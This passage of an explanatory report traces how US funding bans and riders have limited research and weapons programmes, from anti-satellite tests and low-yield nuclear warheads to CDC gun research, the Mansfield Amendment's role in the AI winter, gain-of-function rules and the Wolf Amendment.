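| December 1985 | A Soviet test after 3 October 1985 | Ban on money for fiscal 1986 |
| November 1986 | A Soviet test after 14 November 1986 | Ban until 1 October 1987 |
| December 1987 | A Soviet test after 4 December 1987 | Ban until 1 October 1988 |

This trigger clause was narrower than the one in the 1992 law on nuclear explosive testing, which a test by any foreign state could set off. Here only a Soviet test counted, and only once the president had certified it. The Soviet Union had suspended its tests, so the American ban would last as long as the Soviets did not resume testing and Congress kept renewing it. Peace Magazine called the arrangement the first significant mutual constraint on the superpower arms race since the SALT II treaty of 1979.

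Reagan objected that the restraint was unequal, because the Soviet Union could more easily stop once it had a working weapon, while the United States had hit only one target. He was right about the military balance, and the ban did preserve the Soviet lead. But that lead also gave Moscow a reason to keep its side of the bargain. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the American system was potentially more capable, and a Soviet test would have freed the United States to resume testing it.

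### What ended the missile

According to GAO's *Status of the U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1985), the antisatellite missile's entry into service had slipped by a year even before the full ban. In June 1985 the Air Force expected the missile to cost $4.1 billion, and GAO expected costs to keep rising. GAO attributed part of the delay to Congress's earlier funding decisions.

Congress's ban on testing made the antisatellite programme's cost and technical problems harder to solve. GAO's *U.S. Antisatellite Program* (1986) called tests against targets "vital" to the programme. By then the Air Force had bought 15 development missiles and had about $62 million in uncommitted programme funds. In March 1986 the White House acknowledged cost and technical problems but blamed many of them on Congress's "own prohibition against testing" (Reagan Library, 1986).

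The law covered only tests against an object in space, so the Pentagon planned to get around it by having the weapon home in on the heat of a star. This could test the sensor, but Peace Magazine judged it too unlike an attack on a satellite to replace a real test.

In May 1987 the White House still planned three anti-satellite tests against targets in 1988, followed by funding for production. Congress renewed the ban that December, and the administration's next budget requested no money for the tests. The Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space* reports that Representative Lawrence Coughlin, a Pennsylvania Republican, said the Pentagon had cancelled the programme because of congressional opposition and numerous development problems.

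Coughlin's explanation fits the timing. Neither rising costs nor the ban can explain the cancellation alone. The administration knew about the rising costs in 1987 and still wanted to go ahead, and a cheaper, more reliable missile would have had more defenders in Congress against the ban. The missile's problems probably made it expendable, and the second renewal of the ban probably determined when it was cancelled.

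In April 1988 the House voted 205 to 197 against continuing the ban indefinitely. It also refused to give the Air Force $100 million for a ground-based anti-satellite weapon that the service had not requested. The last ban expired on 1 October.

### After the ban expired

Aviation Week (1988) reported that by November 1988 the Pentagon was planning to restart work on anti-satellite weapons, this time with interceptors launched from the ground and from ships. The Soviet Union collapsed three years later, which removed the main reason for building them. None of the planned interceptors entered service as an anti-satellite weapon.

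The United States did not destroy another satellite until February 2008, when a Navy cruiser shot down a failed American reconnaissance satellite. The government said it wanted to keep the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground. The ban had been in force for less than three of the more than 22 years since the 1985 test, and the end of the Cold War explains more of that gap than the law does.

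In 2008 a US cruiser shot down a satellite with a modified interceptor that the Pentagon had built for missile defence. Congress's bans in the 1980s had stopped one anti-satellite programme but left open other ways to gain the same ability. The White House had warned of the same problem in 1987, saying that any treaty would be hard to define because systems built for other purposes could attack satellites.

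In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests, which scatter debris that can hit other spacecraft. The pledge was a presidential policy, so a later president could drop it without asking Congress.

### A ban on research that "could lead to" a weapon

The Air Force had trouble destroying Iraq's underground bunkers in the 1991 Gulf War. Weapons designers began to study whether a very small nuclear warhead could destroy such bunkers with less damage to the surroundings, and the Energy Department started a study of a "precision low-yield weapon".

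In 1993 the House Armed Services Committee moved to stop work on very small nuclear warheads. Its members argued that these warheads would "blur the distinction between conventional and nuclear conflict" and make other countries more likely to use nuclear weapons. They also worried about the coming talks on a worldwide test ban and on extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and argued that precision conventional bombs were making small nuclear weapons less useful.

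Congress included the resulting provision, named after Representatives John Spratt of South Carolina and Elizabeth Furse of Oregon, in the defence authorization act for fiscal 1994. It barred the energy secretary from doing or sponsoring any research or development that "could lead to the production" of an American low-yield weapon, unless that weapon had entered production by 30 November 1993. The ban had no expiry date and, like the 1992 testing law, restricted the government's conduct as well as its spending.

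The law defined "low-yield" as less than five kilotons, a third of the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Older weapons with low-yield settings could stay in service. The five-kiloton limit had little technical meaning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapon Initiatives* (2004). A former weapons director at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory said that most concepts for substantially reducing unintended damage had yields above five kilotons, while lower-yield concepts were at an early stage of research. The ban therefore applied mainly to work that was far from producing a weapon.

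The ban still allowed work to design test devices below five kilotons, make existing weapons safer or more reliable, and address the spread of nuclear weapons. The negotiators explained that scientists might need to study small warheads to understand what terrorists could build.

### Did the ban chill research?

The words "could lead to" caused the most dispute, because almost any study of a small nuclear explosion might help someone design a small weapon. The Congressional Research Service noted that a paper study, a computer model or an experiment on metals might be illegal if someone could connect it to eventual production.

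In March 1999 the Energy Department's general counsel advised that the legality of work on low-yield nuclear weapons was "highly fact dependent". This raised doubts about whether the department could help the Pentagon study ways to attack buried targets. In 2000 Congress removed those doubts by expressly allowing the limited research the study needed.

The George W. Bush administration asked Congress to repeal the provision in 2003, saying it had a "chilling effect" on weapons designers and hampered the training of new ones. The 1999 advice supports the first complaint, since the government's own lawyers could not draw a clear line. But in the rationale it sent to Congress, the administration did not identify a specific experiment that the ban had prevented.

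The laboratories wound down their advanced-design teams in the mid-1990s because the Cold War was over and the government had stopped developing new warheads. The ban probably made scientists more cautious about some studies, but it did not cause the general decline in weapons design.

Supporters of the ban had weak evidence of their own. In a Senate speech reproduced by the American Institute of Physics, one supporter argued that no country had developed lower-yield nuclear weapons since the ban began. Opponents of the ban replied that no other country had such a law and that India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons in 1998 anyway. Outsiders also had no reliable way to know what foreign laboratories were designing.

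### What replaced the ban in 2003

Much of the debate concerned where research ended and development began. The Energy Department builds warheads in numbered phases. Through phase 2A, the laboratories study a concept, test some parts, and estimate the cost of a design. In phase 3, they turn one design into a weapon that a factory can make, and the cost typically rises to hundreds of millions of dollars.

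In May 2003 the Senate voted 51 to 43 against an attempt by Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy to keep the ban. Jack Reed of Rhode Island then proposed allowing research but prohibiting work from phase 3 onwards. John Warner of Virginia offered an alternative that also allowed research before phase 3, but let the department enter phase 3 if Congress specifically authorized it. Reed said the difference was that the administration would have to get a prohibition lifted under his version and get an authorization under Warner's. Warner agreed with that description, and the Senate adopted his version by 59 votes to 38.

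The House wanted to keep a narrower ban, but negotiators adopted the Senate's approach. Bush signed the repeal on 24 November 2003, six days before the ban's tenth anniversary. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had insisted that the purpose was study and "nothing more", according to the Arms Control Association's *Congress Approves Research on New Nuclear Weapons*.

In March 2004, after the ban ended, a manager at the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, said the agency had no Pentagon requirement for low-yield research, no money set aside for it and no plans to start any. This suggests that the ban had not been holding back strong Pentagon demand.

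### Refusing the money

The administration did want a nuclear bomb that could burrow into the ground before exploding, the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, which would have been a modified version of an existing bomb. The Air Force hoped it would reach a depth of 30 metres, compared with 6 metres for the weapon it already had, according to Physics Today's *Pentagon revamps nuclear doctrine*. Supporters said a deeper explosion would destroy bunkers with a smaller yield and less fallout.

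Critics doubted that any such weapon could spare civilians. The Congressional Research Service cited an estimate that a five-kiloton nuclear explosion 30 feet underground near Damascus, with the wind blowing towards the city, would kill 230,000 people within two years.

For fiscal 2005 the administration asked for $27.6 million for the penetrator, almost twice its request for the year before. Congress provided no money. David Hobson, an Ohio Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the Energy Department's budget, led the opposition, although his party controlled Congress and the White House. The administration made a smaller request the following year and withdrew it in October 2005.

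Congress at first supported studies of a Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design meant to be easier than ageing warheads to maintain without explosive tests. As the project moved closer to development, Congress refused the Energy Department's entire request of about $89 million for fiscal 2008 because it wanted the administration to explain its nuclear strategy first. It refused funding again the next year, and President Barack Obama ended the project in 2009.

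Congress did not need to define research to refuse funding in either case. A weapon in development needs new money every year, so a majority on the right committee can stop it by giving it no funding. But a refusal applies only to that year. From fiscal 2021, Congress funded work on another new warhead, the W93, for the Navy's submarines.

### The low-yield warhead that Congress approved

In February 2018 the Trump administration proposed lowering the yield of a small number of submarine warheads, arguing that the United States needed a prompt way to answer a limited nuclear attack. Critics replied that low-yield warheads would make nuclear war more likely, much as Spratt and Furse had argued in 1993.

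The 2003 law required the administration to ask Congress first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New Nuclear Warheads* (2018). Congress agreed in August 2018. The same act weakened the remaining condition for future weapons, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Before starting phase 3 on a low-yield weapon, the energy secretary now only has to request money specifically for it, rather than obtain specific authorization, though Congress can still refuse to fund it.

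In 2019 the House, by then under Democratic control, voted to forbid deployment of the new W76-2 warhead, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the ban. The Pentagon confirmed in February 2020 that the Navy had deployed the warhead.

The 1993 ban applied only to weapons with yields below five kilotons. It is unclear whether it would have covered the W76-2, because the government has not published the warhead's yield, which outside analysts put at about five kilotons. If the yield is even slightly below five, the work would have been illegal, because the ban's exception for modifying existing weapons covered only safety and reliability.

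### Why tests are easier to ban than research

Other countries can track the launch and debris from a test against a satellite, and members of Congress can tell whether the Pentagon has broken the law. When the Air Force aimed at stars instead, this was also public, and critics could explain why it was a poor substitute.

Research on a small warhead may consist of a few people running calculations in a secure laboratory. Spratt-Furse could allow a calculation meant to help understand a terrorist's bomb but prohibit the same calculation if it was meant to help design an American one. Congress had to rely on the laboratories' lawyers to enforce this distinction. There is no public sign that anyone broke the rule, but a violation would have been hard to detect.

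Congress dealt with this problem through closer control of the budget. A 2002 law required the Energy Department to request funds separately for each new or modified weapon in phase 3 or beyond, while earlier studies shared a single line. The separate requests gave members a clear point at which to refuse funding, and after the 2003 repeal this approach left scientists free to think about designs without consulting a lawyer. Congress has since replaced the rules for formatting these requests.

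The disadvantage is that the decision comes late. By phase 3 the laboratories know much of what they need, and a weapon based on an existing design can be ready quickly. The Navy deployed the W76-2 within 18 months of Congress's approval, so opponents had only one annual defence bill in which to stop it.

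## Why do some funding limits stop more research than they forbid?

The Spratt-Furse ban left weapons scientists unsure which calculations were legal. A rider on gun violence had a much larger effect on work it did not prohibit. For fiscal 1997, Congress barred the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, from using its injury-prevention money to "advocate or promote gun control". The rider did not mention research, yet the CDC funded very little gun research for about two decades.

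When a funding limit is vague, the safe choice for officials is to refuse any study that comes close to violating it, even when lawyers say the study is legal. Officials who approve a study that offends the limit's sponsors may have to defend it at a hearing, and their agency may lose money the next year. They rarely hear again about a study they turn down. Scientists who cannot count on grants choose other subjects and train their students in those, so a field can stay small long after everyone agrees on what the limit means.

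### A rider that did not mention research

Representative Jay Dickey, who also co-sponsored the embryo rider, put the gun provision into the spending bill with lobbying support from the National Rifle Association, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*. *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* (Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues, 2013) traces the provision to studies that had linked gun ownership to health harms, and reports that it left CDC officials and researchers uncertain about what they could study.

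Congress also cut the CDC's budget by $2.6 million, the amount it had spent on gun research the year before, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. David Hemenway, who directs an injury research centre there, said the cut made clear that any gun research would bring the CDC before the Appropriations Committee and put large amounts of its funding at risk.

Gun-rights advocates reject this account. Lott's (2019) testimony to a House subcommittee, *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms*, called it an "article of faith" that the National Rifle Association had prevented research. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy*, in America's 1st Freedom, describes the freeze as "non-existent". They are right that the law allowed research. PolitiFact reports that in 2016 the CDC told Senator Tom Carper of Delaware that the government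 could fund gun studies despite the rider.

The CDC's answer to Carper is also the best evidence that wording was not the main obstacle. The agency knew it could fund the research but mostly did not. Its grant history also fits this explanation. PolitiFact found that the CDC briefly continued to fund gun studies after the rider passed. The money fell sharply after 1999, when Mark Rosenberg, who ran the agency's injury centre, lost his job. The text of the rider had not changed, but officials had now seen that they could lose their jobs over the subject.

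### How much gun research was lost

Stark and Shah (2017), in *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence and Other Leading Causes*, compared 30 leading causes of death in the United States. They used each cause's death rate to predict how much federal research money and how many papers it would attract from 2004 to 2015. Gun violence research received $22 million, 1.6 percent of the predicted $1.4 billion. Researchers published 1,738 papers on gun violence, 4.5 percent of the predicted number. Gun violence killed about as many people as sepsis but received less than 1 percent as much research funding.

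These figures show how neglected the subject was, but not how much of the neglect the rider caused. The study has no data from before 1996, and injuries generally receive less money than diseases. Falls ranked even lower than guns on funding.

*Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, by Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), offers a better test because its data begin 15 years before the rider. They measured gun-violence papers as a share of all papers in clinical, life and social sciences, and looked for the years when the trend changed.

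| Period | Yearly change in gun violence's share of papers |
|---|---|
| 1984–1996 | Up 17.8% |
| 1996–2002 | No clear change |
| 2002–2011 | Down 8.4% |
| 2011–2018 | Up 20.4% |

Overall growth stopped in the year Congress passed the rider. The break was sharpest in clinical research, where the share had been rising by about 21 percent a year. In the social sciences, where the CDC's money probably mattered less, growth continued until 2001. That pattern suggests that the rider and the budget cut caused the break. But the social sciences then had the steepest long decline, which is harder to explain by changes at one health agency. Some researchers may have lost interest because gun murders had fallen sharply during the 1990s.

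Congressional Digest cites a study that found a 64 percent fall in gun-violence publications between 1998 and 2012. But Chien and colleagues describe earlier work that found the number of papers stayed roughly level over those years while the rest of science grew, so the field shrank relative to the rest of science.

Some of the work moved to other funders within the government. The rider originally covered only the CDC, and the National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, continued to pay for gun studies, but it favoured different questions. *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* (Lin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 percent of the papers funded by health agencies dealt with suicide, compared with 7 percent of those funded by the National Institute of Justice. Suicides account for more than half of American gun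 deaths, so crime research was a poor substitute for the health research that the CDC had dropped.

The field also lost people and data. In The Politic's *The Right to Research*, a researcher who entered the field around 2010 says she could count fewer than ten people in public health who worked on gun violence full time. *Information Needs and Data Harmonization* attributes today's fragmented gun-injury records to the long gap in funding. An agency can restart grants within a year, but training researchers or building consistent records takes much longer.

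### Two clarifications and an appropriation

Congress extended similar wording to NIH in 2011. In January 2013, after the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, President Obama told the health agencies in a memorandum that the rider did not stop them from studying the causes of gun violence. NIH then used the word "firearm" in a funding announcement for the first time, according to *Shirtsleeves to shirtsleeves in three research generations* (2024). Funding remained small, and *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research* counts three NIH studies explicitly about firearm injury after the memorandum.

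In March 2018, after more mass shootings, Congress left the rider's text unchanged but added a sentence to the report accompanying that year's spending law, noting that the health secretary considered the CDC free to study what causes gun violence. The sentence, which America's 1st Freedom reprints, was not binding. Daniel Webster, a gun-policy researcher, told Connecticut Public (2018) that the CDC had been willing to look at uncontroversial projects, such as mediating disputes between gangs, but that he did not believe it would examine other kinds of solutions.

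In December 2019 Congress provided $25 million for gun research for fiscal 2020, split evenly between the CDC and NIH (Nonprofit Quarterly, 2019). Over the next three years the CDC awarded about $49 million and NIH about $100.5 million, according to *Lifting of federal funding ban tied to increase in gun violence research* (Poitras, 2024), a summary of a study in JAMA Surgery. Once Congress had shown that it wanted the research, the agencies spent about twice what it had set aside.

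Registered clinical trials rose by 90 percent and publications by 86 percent between 2017–2019 and 2020–2022. Grants awarded in 2020 cannot account for all of this growth, because a study often takes years to produce a paper. Gun deaths also rose during the pandemic, which drew attention to the subject, and publications had been growing since 2011. About funding, 47 percent of the papers the study reviewed from 1985 to 2022 reported none. Megan Ranney, the public health dean at Yale who led the study, called federal money "a motivator and legitimator" for researchers. If she is right, researchers also take a grant to another laboratory as a sign that the subject is safe to work on.

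The two clarifications changed what officials could say about the rider, but the appropriation made it less risky to act on them. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues described federal support as "precarious" and cited recent proposals to end it. Congress restored the money without repealing the rider, so a future cut could revive the old caution without any new legal restriction.

### The Mansfield Amendment

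Congress had tried to narrow the Pentagon's research with a loosely worded limit a generation earlier. Section 203 of the defence authorization act for fiscal 1970 barred spending the act's money on any project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Its sponsor, Senate majority leader Mike Mansfield of Montana, thought civilian agencies should pay for research of general scientific interest.

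AIP's *Physics Today* reported in February 1970 that some university scientists worried that if they described their work as useful to the armed forces, they might have to defend it to militant students who had believed it was pure science. Other scientists welcomed the prospect of less military influence on campus. The magazine described fundamental physics as one of the most vulnerable fields.

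In April 1970 Mansfield asked Congress's auditor, the GAO, to review how the Pentagon was applying the section. His request led to the GAO report *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*.

That July the Air Force explained its own approach in AIP's *Physics Today*. The projects that were doubtful under section 203 were worth far less than the budget cut the service already had to make, so it used the section mainly to decide what to cut. It also looked critically at projects funded with money left over from earlier years, which section 203 did not cover, because it wanted to respond to Congress's intent and not just "the specific letter of the law". The section therefore stopped little research by itself, but it influenced which projects survived the shrinking budget, including some it did not legally cover.

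The strict test lasted one year. For fiscal 1971 Congress required only that research have, in the defence secretary's opinion, a "potential relationship" to a military function, which almost any research in computing or physics could meet.

### Did it end the first AI boom?

Histories of AI often cite the Mansfield Amendment as a cause of the first "AI winter", the collapse in funding and confidence in the mid-1970s. The claim is plausible because the field had few other sources of money. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) found that AI's growth had depended largely on public investment, and that most of the federal share came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and other parts of the Pentagon. In the 1960s ARPA, as DARPA was then called, gave large grants with few conditions to laboratories at universities such as MIT and Stanford. A rule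 requiring military relevance could therefore affect most of the field at once.

The timing does not fit well. In 1971, after Congress had relaxed the test, ARPA began a five-year programme on understanding speech, which cost about $15 million and had specific targets, including a vocabulary of 1,000 words. So the agency was still starting large AI projects, though it now asked for defined results. Funding was tightest in 1974 and 1975, several years after the strict wording had lapsed.

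People who were there give other reasons. Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, blamed his colleagues. He recalled that they had promised the agency too much, then promised even more in the next proposal because they could not admit that the last one had fallen short. J.C.R. Licklider, who had founded ARPA's computing office in 1962, returned to run it in 1974 and found managers pressing for military applications. George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, wanted to know what each AI project would achieve and for whom.

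Heilmeier's demands resembled Mansfield's, and the amendment probably made them easier to impose, but by 1975 no law required them. DARPA's leaders could see for themselves that the results were disappointing. The speech programme's best system met its main targets in 1976, but only under narrow conditions, and DARPA did not fund the planned successor.

Funders disappointed with results also cut support where the amendment did not apply. In 1966, three years before the amendment passed, an expert committee found machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American agencies withdrew most of their support. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that AI research had not produced the promised results, and Britain ended funding for AI at most of its universities. Lighthill had no say over American budgets,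 but his report gave American sceptics a respected source to cite.

The amendment therefore looks like an early contributor to a change in how the Pentagon chose research, but a minor cause of the cuts. The case for blaming it would be stronger if funding had fallen in 1970 and recovered when the wording softened. The downturn was also temporary, as DARPA returned to AI on a large scale between 1983 and 1993 through the programme described in *Strategic computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002).

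### When does an experiment make a pathogen more dangerous?

Gain-of-function research alters a virus or other microbe in ways that can make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts. Scientists use it to predict how viruses may evolve and to design vaccines. Critics fear that an altered pathogen could escape from a laboratory and start a pandemic. To limit this research, officials have to classify an experiment by its likely result before anyone has done it.

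On 17 October 2014 the Obama administration stopped funding new projects that would make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more deadly or transmissible. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop until experts had assessed the risks, leaving many unsure how to proceed, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. BioWorld's *Regulatory front* (2014) noted that the request was voluntary and applied to researchers regardless of who funded them.

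The pause halted 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them go ahead, five on influenza and five on MERS. Some of the MERS work adapted the virus to mice so that scientists could test treatments on them. This changes which animals the virus can infect, so it sounds like the kind of experiment people feared, but its purpose was to protect people. NIH could correct such cases because the pause was an executive policy that allowed exceptions. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when a new system for reviewing risky proposals was ready.

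After the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress passed bans that depended mostly on where the research took place. The omnibus spending law for fiscal 2023 forbids the health department to fund research by foreign entities in "countries of concern" if it involves pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The law also barred money for the Wuhan Institute of Virology by name. Officials can apply such bans with a list of countries and the address of a laboratory, but the bans do not cover the same experiment in an American laboratory.

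For research at home, the Biden administration tried to write clearer rules. Its May 2024 policy extended special review to more studies, though fewer than the administration had first proposed, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticized the government's approach as too lax, gave the policy an A minus for being clearer and more specific. The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, but President Trump replaced that plan the day before.

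### The 2025 order

Trump's executive order of 5 May 2025 told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research and gave the White House science office 120 days to write a new policy. Violators could lose federal life-science grants for five years, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The order's drafters said it would "discourage subjective interpretation", but several experts told *Science* the next day that its wording was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health.

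Within two days, NIH stopped accepting applications for such research and announced that it would suspend existing grants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June it gave scientists 13 days to report any project that might fit the definition. They had to include unfunded collaborations and adjacent research, the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky 'gain of function' research 'effective immediately'* reported.

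The promised policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the White House's deadline. In September 2025, after the deadline had passed, critics of gain-of-function research worried that no meaningful restrictions would follow (Reason, 2025). Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, saw no practical reason for the delay.

The temporary suspension used a loose definition and stopped work far removed from the experiments that worried the public. Forty projects that NIH had paused in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the new policy. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some concerned antibodies and had no direct connection to altering a pathogen.

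The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) has a longer definition, but it relies on similar judgements. It bans federal funding for research with a biological agent that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes are:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from reversed versions of life's molecules
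- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist drugs or evade detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

The last outcome is fairly easy to recognize, but most of the others are matters of degree. For example, bacteria become resistant to drugs in ordinary experiments, and whether that could seriously harm society depends on the microbe, the drug and the chance of escape. Anyone who tries to define superintelligence in a law will face a similar problem, because the definition must cover something no one has yet built.

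The policy has a second category for uncertain cases. If research "could potentially" produce one of the outcomes, a single independent board must review it before an agency can fund it. "Could potentially" means that experts see a "non-trivial likelihood" of the outcome, which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. The board should answer within 90 days. This may reduce the chilling effect, since scientists can get a ruling in advance instead of guessing.

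The penalties will often lead a cautious scientist to choose a different experiment, even when the rules would allow the original one. Scientists must state in writing whether their work falls into either category. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. If they fail to recognize and report it, they can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding, and their university can also lose money. The board may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered.

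Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to chill all infectious disease research. Lipsitch, who favours tighter control, said its effects could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology warned that its broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director praised the policy as the first explicit prohibition on such research.

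How much research the policy stops will depend on instructions that agencies were due to issue in mid-November 2026. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up review panels. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the agencies' guidance and the new review system are in place. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A scientist may therefore use software to design a new pathogen, but the policy applies to any proposal to make it.

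The policy also affects work the government does not pay for. Universities that receive federal life-science money must look for dangerous research funded by others and report it every year. Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules, though refusing may hurt their chances of getting grants later. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research, whoever pays for it, would take a new law.

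## What happens when the executive branch evades or rejects a ban?

In May 2011, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, met with Chinese officials in Washington three weeks after Congress had barred his office from spending money on such meetings. The Justice Department had advised him that he could. Congress's auditor concluded that his office had broken the law, and Congress cut the office's budget, but no court ever ruled on the dispute. CDC officials, by contrast, did not fund gun research that the law allowed because they feared Congress.

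### Who enforces a funding ban

An agency's own lawyers apply a ban first, because they advise officials before any money is committed. In a hard case they can ask the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions the rest of the executive branch treats as binding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also issues opinions, often when a member of Congress asks, but agencies can disregard them.

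Officials who break a ban risk criminal penalties under the Antideficiency Act, but no prosecution is known. The Justice Department would have to bring the charges, so an official who followed the department's own advice is unlikely to be charged. Violations more often lead to a reprimand and a report to Congress.

Private citizens can sue only if the spending harms them in a way that courts recognize, as it did the two scientists in *Sherley v. Sebelius*. This is easier to show when the government uses the money against them. Since December 2014 a rider has barred the Justice Department from using its funds to stop states from carrying out their medical marijuana laws. In 2016 the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that defendants who had fully complied with state law could use the rider to block their prosecutions. Violations of research bans rarely give anyone grounds to sue,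 because a forbidden experiment may harm nobody in particular.

That leaves Congress, which can cut an agency's budget or tighten the ban in its next spending bill.

### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up an office under John Poindexter, President Reagan's former national security adviser. Its main project, Total Information Awareness, was meant to detect terrorist plots by searching for patterns in huge collections of records, such as travel bookings, purchases and phone calls. Critics saw it as a plan for mass surveillance of Americans.

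In February 2003 Congress first made further funding for DARPA's Total Information Awareness programme depend on a report about the programme and its effects on privacy, and barred its use on Americans without a new law. DARPA delivered the report in May and renamed the programme Terrorism Information Awareness. John Poindexter, who headed the office running it, announced his departure that summer after an outcry over another of the office's projects, an online market for betting on events such as terrorist attacks.

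In September 2003 Congress ended the programme's funding in section 8131 of the defence appropriations act for fiscal 2004. The ban covered money in "this or any other Act". It also covered any successor programme and the components DARPA had developed, anywhere in the government, so renaming the programme or moving it to another agency would not have avoided the ban.

The same section exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" used in foreign intelligence against terrorism. A classified annex described those tools, and the secret intelligence budget funded them. Agencies could use them only in military operations abroad, or in foreign intelligence work done wholly overseas or wholly against non-US citizens.

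In February 2006 the journalist Shane Harris, citing documents and intelligence sources, reported in *National Journal* that two of the programme's most important parts had moved to a research group at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The prototype system for combining the tools was now called "Basketball", and the software to help analysts anticipate attacks was called "Topsail". At a Senate hearing that month, Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had led the effort to close the programme, asked whether Poindexter's projects were continuing elsewhere. General Michael Hayden, a former NSA director who was then deputy director of national intelligence, said he would answer in closed session.

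This is good evidence that the work continued, but it does not show that anyone broke the law. The exception may well have covered both projects, though outsiders cannot check without the annex. If it did, Congress had approved moving the work, but only members with access to the secret budget could know the details. The ban did close DARPA's office and end the public programme. According to Harris, it also ended research on protecting people's privacy, which the intelligence agencies did not continue.

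### The Wolf Amendment

Holdren directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Its budget went through a House subcommittee chaired by Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who persistently criticized China over human rights and spying. In April 2011 Wolf put a rider into the full-year continuing resolution that barred NASA and Holdren's office from using their funds to work "bilaterally in any way with China or any Chinese-owned company" unless a later law specifically authorized it. The rider also barred NASA from hosting official Chinese visitors.

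The rider conflicted with an agreement under which the United States and China had cooperated on science since 1979. The agreement named the White House science office as the American coordinator, and Holdren had signed its latest extension that January. From 6 to 10 May, his office took part in two rounds of talks with Chinese officials, on subjects including China's rules on government purchasing and intellectual property, and hosted a dinner for them. The office put the cost at about $3,500, including the time of nine employees.

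The Justice Department's *Prohibition of Spending for Engagement of OSTP with China* (2011) argues that the president alone conducts diplomacy, which includes choosing who represents the country and letting them prepare. It says that Congress may refuse to fund many things but may not use a spending condition to control a power that it could not control directly. The department concluded that most, if not all, of OSTP's planned activities counted as diplomacy and could continue despite the rider. Much of its support came from its own earlier opinions and from presidents' objections to other bills. Under this reasoning, the rider still applied to anything that was not diplomacy, such as an ordinary research contract with a Chinese company.

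GAO reached the opposite result in October 2011, as Armstrong (2011) explained to a House subcommittee in *Office of Science and Technology Policy*. OSTP did not deny that the rider covered its meetings. GAO left the question of whether the rider was constitutional to the courts. Because it applies a law as written until a court strikes it down, GAO found that OSTP had violated both the rider and the Antideficiency Act.

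Wolf asked the Justice Department to hold Holdren "to full account", according to SpaceNews. The request was unlikely to succeed because Holdren had acted on the department's advice.

Congress then cut the budget of the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) by more than $2 million over meetings that had cost $3,500. Physics Today's *Holdren's China talks may result in big budget cut for OSTP* (2011) reports that the House committee wanted to give the office $3 million, less than half of its $6.6 million for fiscal 2011, while the Senate had passed $6 million. The final law provided $4.5 million. Chemistry World's *Office of Science and Technology Policy has its funding cut* quotes Wolf's spokesman as saying, "This is to send a message."

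The same law softened the rider by allowing some activities that posed no risk of transferring technology. By April 2012 Holdren had agreed to give Congress 30 days' notice of bilateral meetings, and the spending bill for fiscal 2013 included the full $5.85 million that his office had requested, according to Physics Today's *Congressman and White House science adviser settle rift over China policy* (2012). The office continued its talks with China, and neither side gave up its view of the Constitution.

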